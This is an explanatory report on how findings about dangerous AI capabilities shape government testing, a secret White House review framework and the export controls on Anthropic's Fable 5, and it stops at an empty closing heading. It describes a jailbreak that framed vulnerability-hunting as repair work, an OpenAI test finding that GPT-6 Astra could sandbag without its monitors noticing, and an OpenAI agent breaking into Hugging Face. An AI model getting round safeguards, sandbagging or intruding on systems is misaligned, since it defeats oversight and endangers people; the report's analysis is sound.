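# How governments, competitors and adversaries use published findings about dangerous AI capabilities

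## What developers publish about dangerous capabilities

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. These companies, government institutes and independent testers publish some of their results, which this report calls findings. Officials, customers, rival firms and would-be attackers can all read these findings, and they want different things from them.

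Most findings appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card, and Fortune (2025) treated the two names as interchangeable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. About sixteen cover chemical and biological weapons and fourteen cover cyberattacks; much of the rest concerns the model's conduct and its ordinary performance at coding, science and office work. Fable and Mythos are the same model in two configurations. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations, an arrangement known as trusted access.

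### From a test to a safeguard

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can materially help cause serious harm. In automated evaluations, the model works through a set of problems and a program marks the answers. In others, people attempt a task with the model's help and experts grade the results.

To decide how to respond to a score on such a test, a developer compares it with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards or other duties apply. Developers set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy that also states what the company will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

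Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Without mitigations, a model at one of these levels may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind sets each level by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to the harm, then working out the minimum set of abilities the model would need. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary of the April 2026 version, notes that each level has a mitigation approach and a recommended level of security.

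Safeguards are measures to prevent the use of a model's dangerous abilities. They include training the model to refuse, limiting who has access, and running classifiers, which are separate filters that screen conversations and block some of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of a test result leading to a safeguard. In tests, the model's cyber abilities were on a par with those of Claude Opus 5, a larger model, so Anthropic launched it with cyber safeguards like those on its most capable models, which no earlier Sonnet had.

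### Who runs the tests

Developers run most of the tests themselves, as Anthropic states in the Mythos 5.1 card. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also test models. Developers sometimes publish these bodies' work in their own documents. For example, the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a section on UK AISI's testing.

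METR (2026), one of the best-known independent evaluators, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Its summary begins by stating that METR took no payment, and that it drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research inside Anthropic. It stated that it did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Anthropic lists METR among the outside testers in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), but this does not mean METR checked anything about biological weapons.

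### One verdict in detail: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. The summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) gives Anthropic's conclusion on chemical and biological weapons in one short paragraph. Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" but not "CB-2" capabilities.

A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic card, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of that background. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic considers rare expert talent the limiting factor for these, so a model reaches CB-2 when it can functionally replace that talent.

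This wording of CB-2 dates from 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an archive that tracks changes to companies' terms, records that the older text referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic describes the new text as a clarification. On a plain reading, it looks like a higher threshold, because a model could greatly help a team of experts long before it could substitute for one of them.

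The summary's evidence is a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which had come out three weeks earlier. Across Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in it. Readers therefore have to consult the Mythos 5.1 card, where Anthropic held its judgement "with some uncertainty". The automated CB-2 tests there include the design of RNA sequences and a prediction task about the protein shell of AAV, a virus that gene therapists use as a carrier. In a published outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR drew attention to how much the decision depends on labour-intensive tests. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had introduced no new automated CB-2 test since May.

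The Mythos 5.2 card, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the human tests. Participants had 16 hours to complete a scenario with the model. One scenario was about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Graders then estimated how long the same work would have taken without the model, which was 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 and 15 for Mythos 5.2. The models save experts a great deal of time, but the resulting plans are still poor, as no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major card, agreed that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asked what higher number would have triggered it. His complaint is fair, because "functionally replacing" an expert has no obvious figure attached, and without one the verdict depends on the developer's judgement.

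Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August because they caught too many harmless questions, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Opus 5.5 got stronger safeguards than Opus 5 because it was more capable, although Anthropic had reached the same threshold verdict, CB-1 and not CB-2, in its July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

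### The same kind of verdict at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, reported that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI had defined this level before the release. A model qualifies if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

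At this level OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the stored copies of the model, isolated it more strictly, monitored its work, including its written reasoning, and made it pass an alignment test before staff could use it. Earlier, OpenAI had announced only that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The closest match to Anthropic's wording is an older decision about biology. In July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, and to switch on the matching safeguards, while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence. The phrase "treat as" lets a developer take precautions without proof, but it leaves outsiders unsure how much the tests had shown.

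Google DeepMind publishes full results in separate safety reports, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and summarises them in its model cards. ConductAtlas reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer Google's newest model, had reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the Critical Capability Level, according to its model card. The alert threshold is set below the Critical Capability Level to give early warning.

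Each company set its own thresholds for these labels, so nobody can rank a CB-1 model from Anthropic against a "High" model from OpenAI by the labels alone.

### Four kinds of information

A card can disclose four distinct things about a dangerous capability. The most basic is that the capability exists. For example, "CB-1" indicates that the model can help with known weapons, but not how it would help.

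Developers have to disclose more to show how strong the ability is, such as scores, comparisons with other models, and estimates like the 8.4 working days. These figures mean little without a baseline, and the main baseline for Opus 5.5 is another Anthropic model.

The next detail is elicitation, meaning how the testers got the ability out of the model. They may have used a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, or the version customers get. They may have given it software tools and plenty of time, or just asked it a question once. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what developers disclose, records such details separately; one entry notes that the model could run Bash and Python code during cyber tests. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A model can also make itself look safer by deliberately underperforming,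 and OpenAI found in adversarial tests that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing.

Finally, developers publish results on how well their safeguards hold, and it matters which layer they tested. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the Astra card on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in normal use. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards.

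A card shows safeguards as they stood at launch, and this information also goes out of date fastest. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of 542 biology prompts on models already in use. Opus 5.5 kept refusing nearly 99% of the hazardous prompts, but the share of benign and borderline questions it answered rose from 37.3% on October 29 to 56.7% on November 5 because Anthropic had adjusted the filters.

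### What different readers could take from the Opus 5.5 card

A regulator learns that Anthropic offers the public a model that the company treats as able to help a person with modest training make a known weapon, and that it relies on safeguards to prevent this. The regulator then has enough reason to ask how robust those safeguards are and who besides Anthropic has checked them.

A buyer cares more about what the safeguards block by mistake. Anthropic reports in the card's summary that Opus 5.5 "rarely over-refused benign requests" on its standard tests. SecureBio's October figure would have given a biology laboratory a very different impression. Both findings can be true, since SecureBio traced the change it saw to filters outside the model, but a laboratory has to deal with both the model's refusals and the filters. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes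 how a researcher and a colleague asked several models about a routine method for clearing human cells out of patient samples. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, and so did four open-weight models, which anyone can download. The colleague, an expert in the method, scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. One question and one grader are weak evidence of which model is better at biology, but the case shows how a safeguard can lead a customer to use another model.

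A competitor can try to win customers by advertising a model that answers questions Claude refuses, or by citing the CB-1 verdict as a reason for caution about Claude. It can also reuse the published figures. Anthropic does this too, generally taking its figures for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards.

The summary's paragraph on biological weapons contains no recipe for an attacker, but it does suggest which model would be worth jailbreaking. The summary also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison when tested as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. An attacker could conclude that it is best to concentrate on getting past those safeguards, while a customer's security team could decide never to run the model without them.

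Anthropic chose to print that sentence. It also chose which tests to run, how hard to push the model in them, and which side of the CB-2 threshold to place it on. If a candid card can bring a government restriction, a lost sale or a rival's advertisement, developers may test less hard and report less.

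## From a company's warning to government review of new models

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of the Mythos models described above, but withheld it from general release because it was so good at breaking into software. The same day, US officials summoned the heads of the largest banks. In June, President Trump ordered classified tests for new models, and by August the White House had a procedure for reviewing them but would not publish it.

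### What Anthropic reported

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected models with similar skills to spread before long, and it wanted defenders to start fixing the flaws first. Through a programme also called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview generally, and said it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class to everyone.

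Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for software flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, and a final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

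The most striking jump was in exploiting the Firefox browser. The researchers tested whether a model could write working exploits for flaws that Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found and Firefox's maker had since fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, which Opus 4.6 never managed. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. That search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning.

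Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately to the software maker and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. For some flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that anyone can use to verify the underlying document once the company releases it. The number of serious flaws was also partly an extrapolation. Professional reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

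### What the British government's testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, so officials did not have to rely entirely on Anthropic's claims. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over completely. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts.

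These results support Anthropic's warning but make the improvement over Opus 4.6 look smaller. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, a much narrower gap than the 181 exploits to two in the Firefox test. This is probably because a network attack includes many steps that older models could already do, whereas the Firefox test isolated one skill that Opus 4.6 almost entirely lacked. The simulated network was also an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

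In May the institute got stronger results from a newer version, which took over the same network in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). That version also solved a second simulation, which the April version had failed. In February the institute had estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace. Officials who had prepared for one company's unusual model were therefore right to assume that others would follow.

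### Bank chiefs and central banks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the bank chiefs at the Treasury on April 7, at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the meeting, that they wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. They summoned only the heads of banks that regulators consider important to the stability of the whole financial system, including Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. They also summoned Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the only one of these banks among Glasswing's launch partners, but he could not attend.

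Regulators in other countries responded within days. The Bank of Canada discussed Mythos with the country's major banks on April 10, and the Bank of England planned to ask bank and insurance executives how they were preparing. UK AISI gave organisations more general advice to install security updates, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs.

The public finding probably did not alert the officials in Washington. Anthropic had already been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, and Bessent and Powell held their meeting on the day of the announcement, so a private briefing is a more plausible trigger than a blog post published hours earlier. Canada's central bank met lenders three days after publication, which makes it a better example of officials responding to a public warning, although Anthropic or the US government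 may also have contacted it privately.

Publication also let officials and banks discuss the problem openly, and gave security teams some technical detail. But a bank could not patch a flaw that Anthropic had not yet disclosed to the software's maker, and Bloomberg reported no specific measure from the Treasury meeting. Banks mainly gained time to strengthen ordinary defences before more attackers had such a model.

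The White House and Anthropic also described the restricted release differently. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox News on April 10 that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had announced the restriction as its own decision and tied a wider release to progress on safeguards. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic had been talking to officials beforehand. In Hassett's version, though, the government already had a say in when a company could release a model, two months before the President signed an order on the subject.

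### Testing agreements in May

On May 5 CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none. Experts from across government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. With the new ones, every major US frontier developer took part in voluntary testing, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

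Mythos was at most part of the reason for this. NIST described the agreements as renegotiated versions of earlier partnerships, and CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Mythos is more closely tied to a possible mandatory review of new models. SecureWorld noted that a day before the announcement, the New York Times had reported that the administration was considering such a review, with Mythos as the catalyst.

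Later in May, CNN (2026) reported that the announcement of the agreements was no longer on the Commerce Department's website, though NIST's own site carries it.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump declined to sign a first draft of the order in May. That draft would have given the government access to new models for 90 days before release, and the version he signed on June 2 cut this to 30 days, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, has one part on defending computer systems and another on reviewing models. It does not mention Anthropic or Mythos.

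In the first part, Trump gave officials 30 days to start strengthening federal network defences. They also had to widen access to security tools, including powerful AI models where appropriate, for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury had the same deadline to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would find and confirm software flaws, prevent duplicate searches, and decide which patches to distribute first. This addresses the problem Anthropic described in April, when one model was finding flaws by the thousand and software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of them. Whatever first alerted Washington, these measures are the best evidence that officials used the warning for defence. By early August the White House had also launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate AI-powered cyber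 defence, according to The Next Web.

The part on models gave officials 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of a model's cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, sets the threshold after consulting other officials. A model that exceeds it is a covered frontier model.

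For a company that takes part, the process would work roughly as follows:

1. While a model is still in development, the company asks the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The company and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of helping the operators of critical infrastructure secure their systems.

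Under the text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although press accounts often describe them as a delay before public release. There is no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The benchmark also measures only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet the order's definition, even though developers' system cards cover both dangers.

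Trump included a disclaimer that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Critics doubted that participation would stay voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order really set up involuntary preapproval, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar case from the political left. Both cite the government's use of export controls against Anthropic's newest models later in June, and OpenAI's decision that month to limit its first release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request.

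The disclaimer means only that the order itself creates no licensing power. Officials can still use their powers under other laws, so a company could decline the review and still have reason to fear what the government might do next.

### The framework that the White House did not publish

The order also required officials to design the voluntary framework, including the terms on which companies would submit models. They finished by the August 1 deadline, and on August 4 White House staff went through it with companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That day Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not intend to publish it. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and the British government did not reply. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

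Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from anonymous sources. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, people briefed on the meetings said a covered frontier model was defined as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. (A closed model's developer keeps its weights, the numbers that make it work, private.) They had seen no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9, one source said that, in effect, the government expected companies to know a frontier model when they built one. The classified benchmark may contain the precise cut-off, but a company that cannot read the benchmark would not know what the cut-off is.

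Under the reported security terms, a company would store the model in a high-security environment for the 30 days, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. These measures protect a dangerous model from theft, but the company would lose much of the use of its newest model for up to a month, which matters when staff rely on such models for their daily work.

White House staff did not let even the companies in the room take away, scan or photograph the document, so they were largely working from memory, Axios reported in September. The final version contained no process for reporting incidents to the public. The omission became more awkward after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A White House official said only that the administration was still working with industry on how to put the framework into practice.

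Outside groups tried to get the framework published. On September 1 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It wants the framework's text, a list of the companies taking part and the legal authority for the programme. In Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), its lawyers asked for quick action because new models were already going through the secret review. They added that Congress might have to decide by September 30 whether to renew legal protections that the government said Gold Eagle needed. More than two dozen groups then wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported on October 13 that it was still unpublished.

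### How much testing has moved out of public view

The administration has hidden an important part of AI model evaluation from the public. Outsiders cannot learn which tests the NSA uses, where it set the threshold, or which models have passed it. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to tell the public anything.

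Authority has also shifted towards the intelligence agencies. In May, NIST called CAISI the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. A month later, Trump's order gave the decision on the threshold to the NSA's director and did not name CAISI. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill on frontier AI, objected that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

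Still, only some evaluation moved from public to secret. Much of the government's testing was never public, and CAISI's first roughly 40 evaluations included models known only to a small circle. Developers have also continued to publish results, including in the cards for GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2, which both came out after the White House had finished the framework. The classified review has not replaced these disclosures, but the public results no longer indicate how the government will treat a model. A company can publish its score and its own threshold, but readers cannot tell which side of the NSA's threshold the model falls on.

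### The case for secrecy, and who benefits from it

The White House has argued that some aspects of the evaluation need to stay confidential, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. There are good reasons to keep the test problems secret. A cyber benchmark may include real flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing those would help attackers. If the NSA published its problems, future models could also learn the answers, which would make the test less accurate. Carlini and colleagues preferred undiscovered flaws to old ones because a model that reproduces a known flaw may be remembering it from its training data. Developers also have legitimate secrets, and would be less willing to hand over an unreleased model without confidentiality.

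These reasons apply much less to the framework. An attacker gains little from knowing how a company applies for review, who decides, how long it takes or what makes an organisation a trusted partner. The order requires officials to classify the benchmarking process but does not require them to keep the framework secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), addressed to Trump, accepts that there may be good grounds to withhold some portions and requests the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Of these, only the standards clearly overlap with what the NSA has reason to protect.

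The coalition, which includes conservative and progressive groups, also argued that sharing a framework with only the largest companies could entrench them. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that smaller and open-source companies were generally absent from the administration's conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, which gave them a chance to shape the rules and learn them early. A company that knows what the reviewers want can plan its security and launch dates accordingly. A smaller rival nearing the threshold would have to guess, and would also find it harder to decide whether to take part at all, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out before the August meeting.

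For now the advantage is probably modest. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would fall outside the framework, and open models are exempt. The largest developers bear the burden of the review, including the month of restricted access to their own models. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang advocates open-source AI, also had staff in the August meetings. The coalition's letter gives no example of a smaller company that has lost business because of the secrecy.

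That could change if the government extends the rules to open-weight models. Officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering this, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Developers of these models would then have to prepare for a review without having seen its terms, and they could not recall a released model if they had guessed those terms wrong.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises letting the NSA's director both set the benchmark and judge models against it. Liu would keep the benchmark secret, but suggests that federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the evaluations independently, and that NIST should publish the criteria for trusted partners. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, but these centres already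 have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. Smaller companies would still not know the NSA's threshold, though they could find out how to qualify for early access to other companies' models.

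## When the US government restricted models their makers had called dangerous

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model with the kind of hacking skill it had warned about in April. Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, and Fable 5 went to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both away from foreign nationals. The company could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it shut both models down worldwide. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

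### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic had notified the government several times before the launch and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. Government testers, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find narrower ones.

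Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak within days. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told Anthropic first. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call arranged to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy did, but added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all companies' frontier models. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

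It is unclear why Amazon was testing Fable. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials were already looking for weaknesses when Jassy called.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours, starting early in the day, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would say only that the threat was to national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. the models were offline.

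### What the jailbreak did

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems, but when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work, it found the flaws in order to fix them. The researchers then did several steps by hand to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

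Moussouris did not think this was a bypass, since fixing bugs and testing the fixes is what defenders most need from a model. Anthropic accepted that it was one but called it minor, because a jailbreak can get past its classifiers without reaching anything dangerous. The classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, which Anthropic had made much wider for Fable than for any earlier model. Anthropic said Amazon's technique reached a borderline case of this kind and gave access only to routine defensive work.

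Administration officials described a far more serious workaround, one that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The two descriptions cannot both be right, and few people could judge between them. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

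### How an export control reached people inside the United States

An export control is a legal restriction on giving a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rules for technologies with both civilian and military uses. A company can usually look up whether its product needs a licence, but BIS can also write privately to a single company to say that a particular export now needs one. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, with no public notice or comment. The department had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

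The letter applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country counts as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. For example, showing a controlled design to an Indian engineer in San Francisco who has a work visa but no green card counts as exporting it to India. Many of Anthropic's employees were foreign persons. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that the order might therefore lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

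Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models might reach such users. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the order covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons.

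A harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user sends a prompt and gets a reply, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

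The government's best reply may be that access gives away the technology bit by bit through distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

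Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote before the letter became public that the legal framework was at least "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

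### The two accounts of the refusal

The administration justifies the restrictions by citing Anthropic's behaviour as much as the jailbreak. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official said that officials had shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". They asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but made no commitment. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

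The next day David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, wrote publicly that Amodei had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to pull the model, and that the government had then acted reluctantly. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In a post quoted by Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Sacks wrote that Anthropic had always said safety must come first, but this time had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". This is a fair challenge, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview in April for lack of good enough safeguards. By its own standards, a hole in Fable's safeguards deserved a serious answer.

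Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei was reachable. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat. The company's source denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

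On the technical point Anthropic had better evidence. It reran Amazon's tests on other models and published the results on June 30:

- Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the same vulnerabilities as Fable.
- Those three could also write the same exploit demonstration. So could every other model tested, namely GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, and even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

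Anyone who wanted these results could have got them without Fable, but an official might still have worried about what else the technique would produce. Amazon's tests used known and planted flaws, so they are weak evidence about whether a skilled attacker could use the technique to find serious new ones. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, all new releases would stop, since no developer knows how to prevent such jailbreaks completely. This is the company's strongest argument, because officials were reportedly asking for guardrails that nobody could bypass.

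### What security researchers and CAISI thought

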